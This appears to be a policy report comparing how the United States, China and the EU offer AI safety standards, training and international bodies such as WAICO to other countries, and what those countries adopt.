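# US and Chinese offers of AI safety standards and training to other countries, and what those countries adopt

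## What is on offer and what counts as adoption

Kenya belongs to two international bodies on artificial intelligence (AI), one founded by the United States and the other by China. The US-founded body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the allied network), in which government institutes work out how to test AI systems. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by one of its members, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists Kenya among the network's ten members. The Chinese-founded body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European standards liaison project in China, lists Kenya as a member.

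Most countries, like Kenya, import most of their AI systems and are still deciding what safety rules to apply to them. Several governments hope to influence the decisions of these adopting countries. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a collection of comments by its experts, compares two plans released three days apart in July 2025. The US AI Action Plan deals partly with exports and standards abroad, while China's Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) is almost entirely about international rules and cooperation. Britain and the European Union also have offers. Which safety rules do adopting countries take up, and from whom?

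Membership in the allied network is a poor guide to what a country has adopted. In February 2026, fifteen months after the network's launch, Kenya still had no dedicated AI law and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019, according to the International Science Council (2026).

### The kinds of offer

The simplest thing to offer is a text. A ministry drafting an AI law can take the structure, definitions or whole articles from an existing one. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), copying spares companies another regime to follow but entrenches existing rules that a new draft could improve.

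A safety standard is a written technical specification of how to assess or reduce an AI system's risks. The law might require only that a company manage its system's risks, and the standard then sets out the steps. A regulator who cites a standard saves a great deal of work but also adopts the choices its writers made, including which risks to test for.

Training is one form of capacity building, which also includes funding, tools and expert help that let a government do something it could not do before. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Training may change a country's rules through the people who receive it. An official who learned to classify AI risks from one country's framework may well use that framework when a minister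 asks for draft rules. But the official may also change jobs, or the minister may prefer another model.

Help with testing belongs there too. The allied network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026. AISI describes it as advice for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting the best performance a model is capable of, and deciding what to log. A regulator that cannot test a system has to take the vendor's word for its safety. Once the regulator's staff can run an evaluation, it becomes worthwhile to legally require systems to pass one, and the staff will probably base that requirement on the method they know.

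The Chinese company Huawei sells "AI in a Box" packages to governments. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, writes that such packages often come with financial incentives and follow-up training that promotes Chinese approaches to governing technology. Thibaut reads the US AI Action Plan as an attempt to compete by offering a better package of the same kind. This is one expert's judgement from 2025, without figures for any country, but the mechanism is plausible. A government that has installed a supplier's system gets that supplier's safety settings and documentation by default, and it will hesitate to pass a rule that the system doesn't meet.

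The last kind of offer is a seat in an international body. WAICO's Council makes the organization's decisions and can set up working groups, so a member government gets some say over texts it may later have to apply, and regular contact with officials who already apply them. SESEC leaves open whether this will produce real pluralism or the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards.

Foreign rules can also spread without being offered. The EU's AI law covers companies that put an AI system on the European market, wherever they are based, so a software exporter in Nairobi or Hanoi may have to follow it whatever its own government decides. Once a country's larger firms comply, its lawmakers have a reason to write matching rules. The EU hopes its law will spread, and according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, it could set a global standard, as the EU's data protection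 regulation did for privacy.

### The European model

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the third model on offer, alongside the Chinese and American ones. It is a risk-based law that places heavier duties on AI systems in higher risk classes, of which the European Commission lists four. In the highest class, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. Providers may sell high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or marks exams, only if they manage the risks, check the data, keep logs and documentation, and arrange for human oversight. They must also put each system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any substantial change. For some types of system, an independent body may have to do the assessment, according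 to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. These high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or a synthetic image. Spam filters and most other systems face no new rules.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

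Two of the main sources of technical standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, works by consensus, and its standards are mostly voluntary. One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps an organization set up an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks it uses to control its AI systems.

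Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory and compliance with a "standard" is voluntary, even where the two contain the same words. A standard can gain legal force when someone with authority refers to it, and how much it gains depends on the wording of the reference. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Standards and Regulations* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of reference. A law can mention a standard with no legal consequence, name it as a favoured way to comply, or make it compulsory. In the second case, a company that follows the standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity" with the law. Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards* describes the two stronger forms in similar terms, as an "acceptable solution" and a legal mandate.

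EN 18286 is a recent European example of the middle degree. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and EN 18286 is a standard for building one. Europe's standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard in support of the Act. At that stage it was an ordinary voluntary standard. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that it became applicable on 14 October, after the EU's Official Journal published a Commission decision on it. Publication in the Journal confers the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a company following the standard now has to show that the company falls short. A company may still prove its compliance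 some other way, but this takes more work and few will choose it.

ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system in the EU AI Act, and asked for a new standard. A country that cites ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore not adopted the EU's rule on quality management, even if the two documents look similar.

Buyers and regulators, as well as parliaments, can make a standard compulsory. IACET (2026), an accreditor of training providers, lists customer contracts and government procurement alongside legislation. If a health ministry's tender for software that reads X-rays requires certification to ISO/IEC 42001, any firm that wants the contract needs the certificate, even though no law has changed. A central bank could do the same through licensing, by letting lenders automate credit decisions only after a test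 to a named standard. Faveri and colleagues class procurement under the government's "power of the purse", and they found new procurement requirements in many of the AI bills before American state legislatures. A standard can also become compulsory in practice without a written requirement. A note from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023) describes governments that never refer to a standard in law but in effect mandate it by building their own computer systems around it, as happened with ISO/IEC 10646, which assigns codes to the characters of the world's scripts.

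A search of statutes alone will thus miss some binding standards and turn up others that a law mentions without giving them legal effect. Standards do not usually gain legal force. ISO/IEC JTC 1 estimates that only a comparatively small number ever support a regulation.

### Five levels of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from a friendly communiqué to a fine for breaking a rule. The level of adoption is how far a country has taken up a foreign approach to AI safety, and five levels are enough to distinguish the main cases.

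| Level | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | The United States and China both signed the voluntary Bletchley Park Declaration on AI safety in 2023, as the Atlantic Council notes | A signed declaration, a joint statement or a vote |
| Take part | Kenya sits in both the allied network and WAICO | A membership list, a course register or a report of a joint test |
| Cite | The allied network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on evaluation, according to AISI | The foreign document's name in a guideline, a strategy or a testing manual |
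| Make binding | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission | A law in force, or a condition in a tender or licence |
| Enforce | A fine from the EU's AI Office, under powers it has held since August 2026, would count | An inspection, a corrective order, a refused licence or a fine |

The last two examples come from the EU because its dates are clear, although it wrote its own rules. They also show why binding and enforcing need separate rows. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, had legal duties for a year before the AI Office could request their documents, evaluate their models or fine them. In a country with a small regulator, the gap could last much longer. The AI Office can now fine developers, but that power is evidence only of a binding rule until the office uses it.

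Countries need not reach these levels in order. A country can copy the AI Act into binding law without belonging to any international AI body, or belong to two such bodies for years without citing either one's documents. A level can also include separate steps, such as signing a treaty and then ratifying it. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement in November 2026, four months after the signing, according to a foreign ministry statement relayed by the independent writer Mchunu (2026) in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*.

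### Why similar texts do not prove influence

Evidence that a binding rule exists does little to show where the rule came from. Comparing the new law with the Chinese, American and European models is a reasonable way to start tracing its origin, but two laws can be similar even if neither drafter read the other's work.

Matching texts may share a source. Under agreements between the European and international standards bodies, a European standard can reproduce an ISO text in full, as the European Commission explains. If a guideline in an adopting country matches such a standard, its drafters may have taken the wording from either the European standard or the ISO text. Trade law makes such matches more likely. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be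 ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The agreement covers goods, so it has less influence on AI sold as an online service. Some governments also seek the overlap. Faveri and colleagues describe the use of the same standards in several countries' regulations as a way to ease trade and to stop companies from choosing the laxest regime.

Two laws may also share a rule because their drafters faced the same problem. Drafters in a country where people keep losing money to phone scams that use cloned voices do not need a European example to think of requiring labels on synthetic audio. The same is true of requiring human oversight of medical software or banning systems that manipulate children. The more obvious a rule is as a response to a harm, the weaker the evidence of borrowing when two laws contain it.

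Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of computing work, and its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas. A foreign law with the same threshold, or with the same eight areas in the same order, would be hard to explain unless its drafters had copied the European text, directly or through a third country's law. Drafting records are better still. They include explanatory notes that name the foreign law used as a model, consultation papers that compare several such laws, and lists of the foreign advisers who commented. Dates can rule out a claim, since a training course can't have shaped a law that parliament passed before the course began.

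Comparing texts can also understate foreign influence. A government may take an idea from abroad and rewrite it thoroughly, perhaps because borrowing openly from Washington, Beijing or Brussels would be awkward at home. Only the drafting history could then show where the idea came from.

### Dates, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: China proposes its Global AI Governance Initiative, which SESEC treats as the groundwork for WAICO.
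- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.
- November 2024: the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) founds the allied network, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.
- 23 July 2025: the US AI Action Plan.
- 26 July 2025: China's Action Plan and, on the same day, its proposal for WAICO, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also dates to the 26th.
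- 16 July 2026: representatives of 29 countries sign WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, as recorded in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

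## China's action plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The official English text of China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has thirteen numbered points, most of them about building and using AI. Points 1 to 3 cover economic opportunity, innovation and the use of AI in industry. The next four cover power supply, networks and data centres (4), open-source software (5), training data (6) and energy use (7). Most of the safety content is in point 10, with shorter provisions in points 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13. Point 11 deals with the United Nations.

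The Action Plan is not legally binding. It has no signatures, deadlines or budget, and no body is in charge of checking progress. Its sentences tend to start with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage", without defining "we". A foreign government can endorse the plan, which is the lowest level of adoption, but there is nothing to comply with until someone turns one of its phrases into a test, a guideline or a law.

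| Point | Safety provision | Who would have to act | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technical safety guidelines for open-source communities | Nobody named | Who writes the guidelines |
| 8 | Faster work on technical standards for security, industry and ethics | National and international standards bodies, industry | Which standards come first |
| 9 | Regular safety assessments of AI in public services such as health care and transport | Governments, as users of AI | How often, and by what test |
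| 10 | Risk assessment, a "widely recognized safety governance framework", a system for testing, shared information about threats | Nobody named | Which risks, which tests, whose framework |
| 12 | Platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments | "Leading countries in AI" | Whose assessments count |
| 13 | Cooperation on safety between AI companies from different countries | Companies | Everything beyond dialogue |

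Point 10 is so broad that a government could agree with all of it and change nothing. One of its items is "categorized and tiered management", which means sorting AI systems by type and degree of risk and controlling the riskier ones more tightly. The EU AI Act does the same, so a country that passes a risk-based law has followed point 10 even if its officials have never read the Action Plan. The reference to a "widely recognized" framework gives China a better chance to promote its own text. The plan names no candidate, but TC260 published its Framework 2.0 two months later, and Chinese officials could offer that document to any government that asked what point 10 means in practice.

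Point 9 is the easiest for an adopting country to act on because it concerns systems the government itself buys. A health ministry could require a yearly safety assessment in its next contract without waiting for parliament to pass a law, though it would still have to find a test to use.

Mutual recognition, in point 12, could change more. It means that a regulator accepts a safety assessment from abroad and doesn't repeat it. Before a laboratory report from Shanghai can count in Nairobi, the two governments have to agree on which risks the test covers, what result counts as a pass, and which laboratories they trust. A country with no laboratory of its own would gain a lot, because it would get tested systems without paying for the tests, but it would also accept the exporter's choice of what to test for. A country that exports no AI would have few assessments to offer in return, even though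 recognition is formally mutual. All this is some way off, as the plan only lists these platforms among the things that leading AI countries might do, alongside joint laboratories and training courses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked for mutually recognized standards on model testing, risk identification and liability at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Chinese business news service Caixin Global.

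In point 8 of the plan, China backs the established standards bodies ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), by ANSI, the US member of ISO, summarizes the plan's standards provisions. It also lists two from other points, a unified system of standards for computing power and standards for AI's use of energy and water. Those two affect which data centre a country builds more than how it tests a model. China can propose texts in ISO and the IEC but needs many other national bodies to agree to them. A country that cites an ISO standard on AI is therefore acting in line with point 8, and quite possibly with European practice as well.

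On 17 July 2026, a year after the Action Plan, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. It has measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Chinese departments have their own staff and budgets, so their plan is more likely than the Action Plan to produce something a foreign ministry can use.

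### The United Nations track

Point 11 of the Action Plan makes the UN the "main channel" for closing the digital divide and building global digital governance. Chinese diplomats were already working on AI through the UN before the plan existed. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States sponsored the first, on safe and trustworthy systems, and China sponsored the second, on capacity building. *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay (Basu, 2026), says the Chinese resolution ties AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. Both resolutions are only recommendations, and because no government opposed either one, support for them doesn't show which countries lean towards Beijing and which towards Washington.

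China and Zambia also co-chair a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which holds events and seminars. Basu puts its membership at eighty, counting both countries and UN entities. That is about twice the number of states that have signed WAICO's agreement, but joining the group commits a government to much less than signing a treaty does.

China promised in point 11 of its action plan to support two bodies that the UN has since set up, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which governments discuss rules. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 contains their terms (UN General Assembly, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in Russian). The Dialogue brought thousands of officials, executives and researchers to Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to *Token diplomacy*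 (Capelouto, 2026). It coincided with the ITU's AI for Good summit, which had a large hall of vendors.

China favours some parts of the UN over others, according to Michael Caster in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a think tank in Bratislava. Caster, who leads the China programme at the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19, says that China prefers processes in which states negotiate with each other, such as parts of the UN's Global Digital Compact. He says it is less supportive of the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society groups take part alongside governments. WAICO, which China proposed on the day it published the Action Plan, is an organization of states, although Point 13 of the plan has "multi-stakeholder" in its title and invites companies and think tanks to talk.

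### What the founding agreement sets up

The agreement of 16 July 2026 makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and the global governance of AI in what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. SESEC describes it as a counterpart, aimed at developing countries, to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. That partnership developed around the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

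Safety is among the stated objectives. The list in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, includes wider access to AI technologies and services as well as safe and ethical AI. The plans for WAICO's actual work are more lopsided. A Chinese-language report by two journalists at the state news agency Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, sets out three priorities:

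1. Capacity building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
2. A platform that matches supply with demand, along with industrial cooperation and open-source projects.
3. Support for the UN, including its Global Digital Compact and its development goals.

The priorities do not explicitly mention safety testing or technical standards. The second priority is the unusual one for a governance body. A government that needs a flood forecasting system, for example, would presumably post the need, and companies or institutes in other member states would offer to meet it. This is a trade service, though safety rules could spread through it, as they can through Huawei's packages.

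A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. According to SESEC, any state can join, and the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. Thailand might become an observer. Its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference about using AI against fraud and human trafficking, but Thailand did not sign.

Control of WAICO depends in large part on how its Council votes. If decisions require consensus, Brazil or Indonesia could block a Chinese draft, and any draft that passed would be mild. If a majority is enough, smaller states that rely on Chinese technology could pass a draft over the objections of larger ones. Sun and Zhou report that the agreement sets out a decision procedure, but neither they nor SESEC describes it. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding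 or how it would function. If China, as host, provides most of the funding, it will probably have a large say in hiring and the programme of work, however the Council votes.

Chinese officials seem to have become less ambitious about standards. When China proposed the organization in 2025, the Foreign Ministry's Ma Zhaoxu expected it to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, the three priorities did not include that task. The Council could still assign it to a working group, whose guidelines might influence ministries that have no others to use. Sun and Zhou, relying on unnamed sources, report that membership will not limit a country's cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The word "unnecessary"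 leaves room for some constraints, but the assurance suggests that members will not have to follow a common set of rules.

### Who signed and who has ratified

Many more countries attended that week's conference in Shanghai than the 29 that signed on 16 July 2026. Official representatives came from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

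Eight more countries signed at the end of the month. A notice from the Foreign Ministry, reproduced in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), has Dominica signing on 30 July and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on the 31st. That makes 37, which is the number on SESEC's list from August:

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30 or 31 July 2026 |
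|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
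| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the organization had 38 "founding members", Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in the briefing that Mchunu relays. He did not name the newest member. In July the ministry had used "founding members" for the first 29 signatories, so the term now seems to cover everyone who has signed so far.

Signing a treaty that needs ratification shows that a government intends to join, but only ratification binds it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 members to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published on 10 November. The other members, including Kenya and Brazil, had only signed by then. Treaties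 of this kind usually take effect after a set number of ratifications, but Xinhua's report doesn't mention one.

In November, WAICO existed mainly as a signed text and a promise to begin operating. Chinese statements have been inconsistent about whether it has been established. Xi Jinping announced in July that the organization had come into being, and the headline of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also presented it as already created. Two days later, Sun and Zhou, at the same agency, described the signing as groundwork for WAICO's formal establishment. Guo's promise in November to promote its "physical operation" fits their version better.

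The August list includes no members of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also missing. Seven Southeast Asian countries signed, but Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines did not. Among the countries whose rules matter most to this report, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Kenya and Brazil signed, and Singapore did not.

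Governments attached different weight to the signing. Kazakhstan and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, while Vietnam had the chargé d'affaires at its Beijing embassy sign. Serbia's signature alarmed Caster, who sees it as a European state lending legitimacy to Beijing's alternative to rights-based governance. But Serbia is a candidate for EU membership and would still have to adopt EU law, including the AI Act, before joining.

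SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people, though China itself accounts for much of that. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. This is probably more useful for predicting what WAICO will do, because it means that most of the help will flow from China to the other members.

### What WAICO is for

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to poorer countries. In his opening speech, Xi called it China's answer to "the call of the Global South", Xinhua reported. Member governments mostly talked about what they hoped to get from it. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, argued in his speech that governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors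 to ethics, but his concrete proposals were a WAICO regional office in Kazakhstan and a "digital bridge" with China.

The open membership fits this account. Strictly, though, a public good is something nobody can be kept from using. China's open-weight models come closest to that, because anyone can download and run them without their country joining WAICO. WAICO could offer course places, computing time or a regional office, but these are scarce, and somebody will decide who gets them. Chinese developers may also be unable to keep releasing free models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that giving weights away leaves these developers unable to charge for them, and that the companies Beijing relies on to achieve its ambitions may run short of money.

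Caster and Basu see WAICO as a channel for state-centred norms. Caster argues that institutions bring officials together, train them, set technical standards and build networks, and that after some years the host's way of doing things comes to be accepted as international best practice. WAICO doesn't have to displace any existing body for this to happen, because its members can carry the habits they pick up into more influential bodies. Basu expected China to build agreement inside WAICO first and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN.

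SESEC's summary of the agreement gives them some support. The agreement's principles include respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and its provision on observers covers states and intergovernmental organizations but doesn't mention companies or human rights groups. But the sovereignty principle also protects members from China. A government that wants European-style rights protections in its AI law can cite it as easily as one that wants to censor chatbots. The signatories also don't seem to be a bloc with one idea of the internet, since they include Brazil, South Africa and Senegal as well as Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Caster concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

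Basu observed in a May 2026 essay that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed, but within ten weeks three dozen had signed up to one of them, WAICO. The essay's larger claim still holds. Many of these governments use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without adopting Chinese views on how to govern technology, and they could sign WAICO's agreement without adopting those views either. A better test of China's influence would be whether WAICO's members begin bringing a common text to the UN's Global Dialogue, and whether that text started as a Chinese draft.

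Blablová thinks it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a norm-setting body. On the evidence available in August 2026, it seemed to her mostly to group together AI projects that China already ran with individual countries. Some of these projects predate the agreement. Basu mentions an AI innovation centre with Laos and another centre in Shanghai for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Caixin Global reports that in July Xi promised further centres with ASEAN, the African Union and other blocs, along with the 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. China made these pledges itself and could keep all of them without WAICO.

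Of the three readings, Blablová's fits the published priorities best. It also explains why governments with very different politics signed, since a country that wants computing power has little reason to refuse a free chance of getting it. Blablová adds that Washington has made China look like the steadier partner by abruptly changing the rules on foreign access to American models. If she is right, WAICO may still affect safety rules, but norms would spread mostly with the models and infrastructure that members install, and only a little through documents. Caster's argument underrates this route.

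In that case, the safety of the exported systems would deserve the most attention. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An importing government with no testing staff would take on that weakness along with the model. She also sees an opportunity for WAICO to push for stricter testing of Chinese models, which would benefit users everywhere, including those in non-member countries. Point 10 of the Action Plan already contains language that would support this.

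## China's training programmes for foreign officials

China was training foreign officials long before it proposed WAICO. It started in 1981 with courses run with the UN Development Programme, and since 1998 it has planned its own. From 2013 to 2018, more than 200,000 people from developing countries attended about 7,000 programmes. Niva Yau gives these official Chinese figures in the Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* (2024). AI is a newer subject. NOW Grenada (2025) published a list of Chinese seminars for spring 2025 that includes a course on AI and the media, along with others on animal diseases and eco-cities.

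### The 2024 plan

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All" at a UN meeting in September 2024. *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024) presents the plan as a way to implement China's General Assembly resolution on capacity building. *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (Backer, 2025) reprints the full English text, which lists five goals and ten actions. In eight of the actions, China is only "ready to" do something, such as build joint laboratories or develop language data. The other two are firmer, and both concern training. China "will" hold short and medium-term AI courses for developing countries and, by the end of 2025, ten AI workshops and seminars.

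Safety is the last of the five goals. Under it, China supports cross-border risk assessment frameworks, drawn up within the UN and with developing countries' interests in mind. China also offered to share its "policies and technical practices in AI testing, evaluation, certification, and regulation". This is the plan's most relevant offer for a country deciding on its own rules, but the plan gives no number or date for it.

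### What China has delivered

A few weeks before Wang's speech, the Chinese government and the UN held a workshop in Shanghai, which CGTN (2024) called a follow-up to the resolution. Two more took place in 2025, at Tsinghua University in May and in Shanghai in October. *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (Zhao, 2025), published in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that foreign officials at the May workshop praised China's leadership on capacity building. *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) describes the October participants' visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, along with cultural activities. Brazil and Kazakhstan both sent officials to the October workshop, according to *AI for all* (Bi, 2025).

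By May 2026 the Group of Friends that China chairs with Zambia had organized three workshops for nearly 200 representatives, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). Fu counted only the group's own workshops, whereas China's pledge of ten AI seminars covered the whole government. Other parts of the government also ran courses. For example, the training institute of China's broadcasting regulator held the AI and media seminar for officials, academics and journalists that Capital FM's *AI and media* (2025) describes. China may well have reached ten, depending on what it counts as an AI seminar.

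The courses have continued since the deadline. The Science Ministry held one in Shanghai in April 2026 with support from CGAIG, a governance centre at Fudan University, which published an account of the lectures (CGAIG, 2026). The following month, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) planned a study tour in Hangzhou with the Chinese government, according to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*.

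| Place and date | Organisers | Length | Participants | Main subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, September 2024 | Chinese government and the UN | 4 days | Nearly 40 countries | Progress and trends in AI | CGTN |
| Beijing, April 2025 | Broadcasting regulator's training institute | 14 days | 30 people | AI in the media | Capital FM |
| Beijing, May 2025 | Foreign Ministry, Tsinghua University | 6 days | 37 people from 35 countries | Cooperation on capacity building | Zhao |
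| Shanghai, October 2025 | East China Normal University | 6 days | 20 countries | Cooperation, with visits to see AI in use | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| Shanghai, April 2026 | Science Ministry, China Internet Network Information Center | 15 days | 21 people from 12 countries | Mostly industrial uses of AI | CGAIG |
| Hangzhou, May 2026 (planned) | UN DESA, Chinese government | 5 days | About 20 officials | AI governance and digital transformation | Digital Watch |

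China seems to use foreign aid to pay for most of the training it offers. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, lists a course in the China Aid Training Program as free. In 2025 China offered Pakistan twenty places on a course about AI and cross-border e-commerce. Pakistan's Finance Division told staff in *Bilateral Seminar on Pakistan Artificial Intelligence and Cross-Border E-Commerce Training* (2025) that their government would pay nothing, and warned that Pakistan could not withdraw a candidate after nomination. In its account of the April 2026 course, CGAIG doesn't say who paid.

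Because places are free, attendance is weak evidence of what a government thinks of Chinese rules. A ministry with no travel budget has good reason to accept a two-week place in Shanghai for a junior official, whichever country's AI law it plans to follow.

### The 5,000 places and the cooperation centres

Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 "opportunities" for training and seminars. Over five years, that is 1,000 places a year, enough for forty courses of 25 people. It would be a large increase on the Group of Friends' workshops, which reached about 200 people in two years. But there are more than a hundred developing countries, so each would get fewer than ten places a year on average. The number is also small by the standards of Chinese aid. Yau counted 21,123 participants in the Commerce Ministry's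 online courses alone in 2021 and 2022.

The pledge's value depends on what counts as an "opportunity". The Commerce Ministry's online programmes lasted from one to sixty days, and a place on a one-day webinar costs China very little. WAICO could organize some of the courses, since capacity building is at the top of its published priorities.

China has also been setting up cooperation centres with individual countries and groups of countries. Basu dates the BRICS centre in Shanghai's Xuhui district to January 2025. Both it and the centre with Laos are meant to help build AI infrastructure and train people, according to Basu, who gives no budgets, staff numbers or course lists for either. In July 2026, Xi promised "AI application cooperation centers" to ASEAN and five other blocs. Judging by the name, they will probably focus more on using AI than on regulating it.

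### What the courses teach

The Science Ministry's course of April 2026 gives a good idea of the balance. Its participants came from Kenya, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Gambia, Pakistan, Brunei, Indonesia and five other countries. The organiser, the China Internet Network Information Center, brought in eighteen lecturers. CGAIG names seventeen of them and groups most by theme:

| Theme | Lecturers | What they spoke about |
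|---|---|---|
| Development and security (CGAIG gives no theme title) | 1 | How China balances the two in governing AI |
| Strategy and theory | 5 | AI and the real economy, the digital economy, AI and China's governance model |
| Applications and industry | 8 | Steel production, health care, seismic exploration, machine vision, smartphones, internet services, telecoms networks, multimodal AI |
| Standards | 1 | China's current work on AI standards |
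| Safety and governance | 2 | "Intelligent transformation" of public governance, information management |

Four of the eight speakers on applications worked for Chinese companies: the phone maker OPPO, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the model developer MiniMax and the telecoms supplier FiberHome. OPPO's speaker discussed business models for AI smartphones. Participants also visited the financial technology company Ant Group and ZKH, which sells industrial supplies.

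The two lectures under "AI safety and governance" may have had little to do with making AI safe. Ma Liang, a professor of government at Peking University, spoke about the transformation of public governance, which sounds like a talk on governments using AI. The other speaker, from the company Midu Technology, covered new approaches to managing information. The talks on standards and on balancing development with security seem closer to what a regulator would need. Between two and four of the seventeen lectures were therefore on safety or regulation, depending on how many of the first two are counted, and none of the listed topics is how to test a model before release. CGAIG lists speakers but not hours, so the shares of teaching time could differ.

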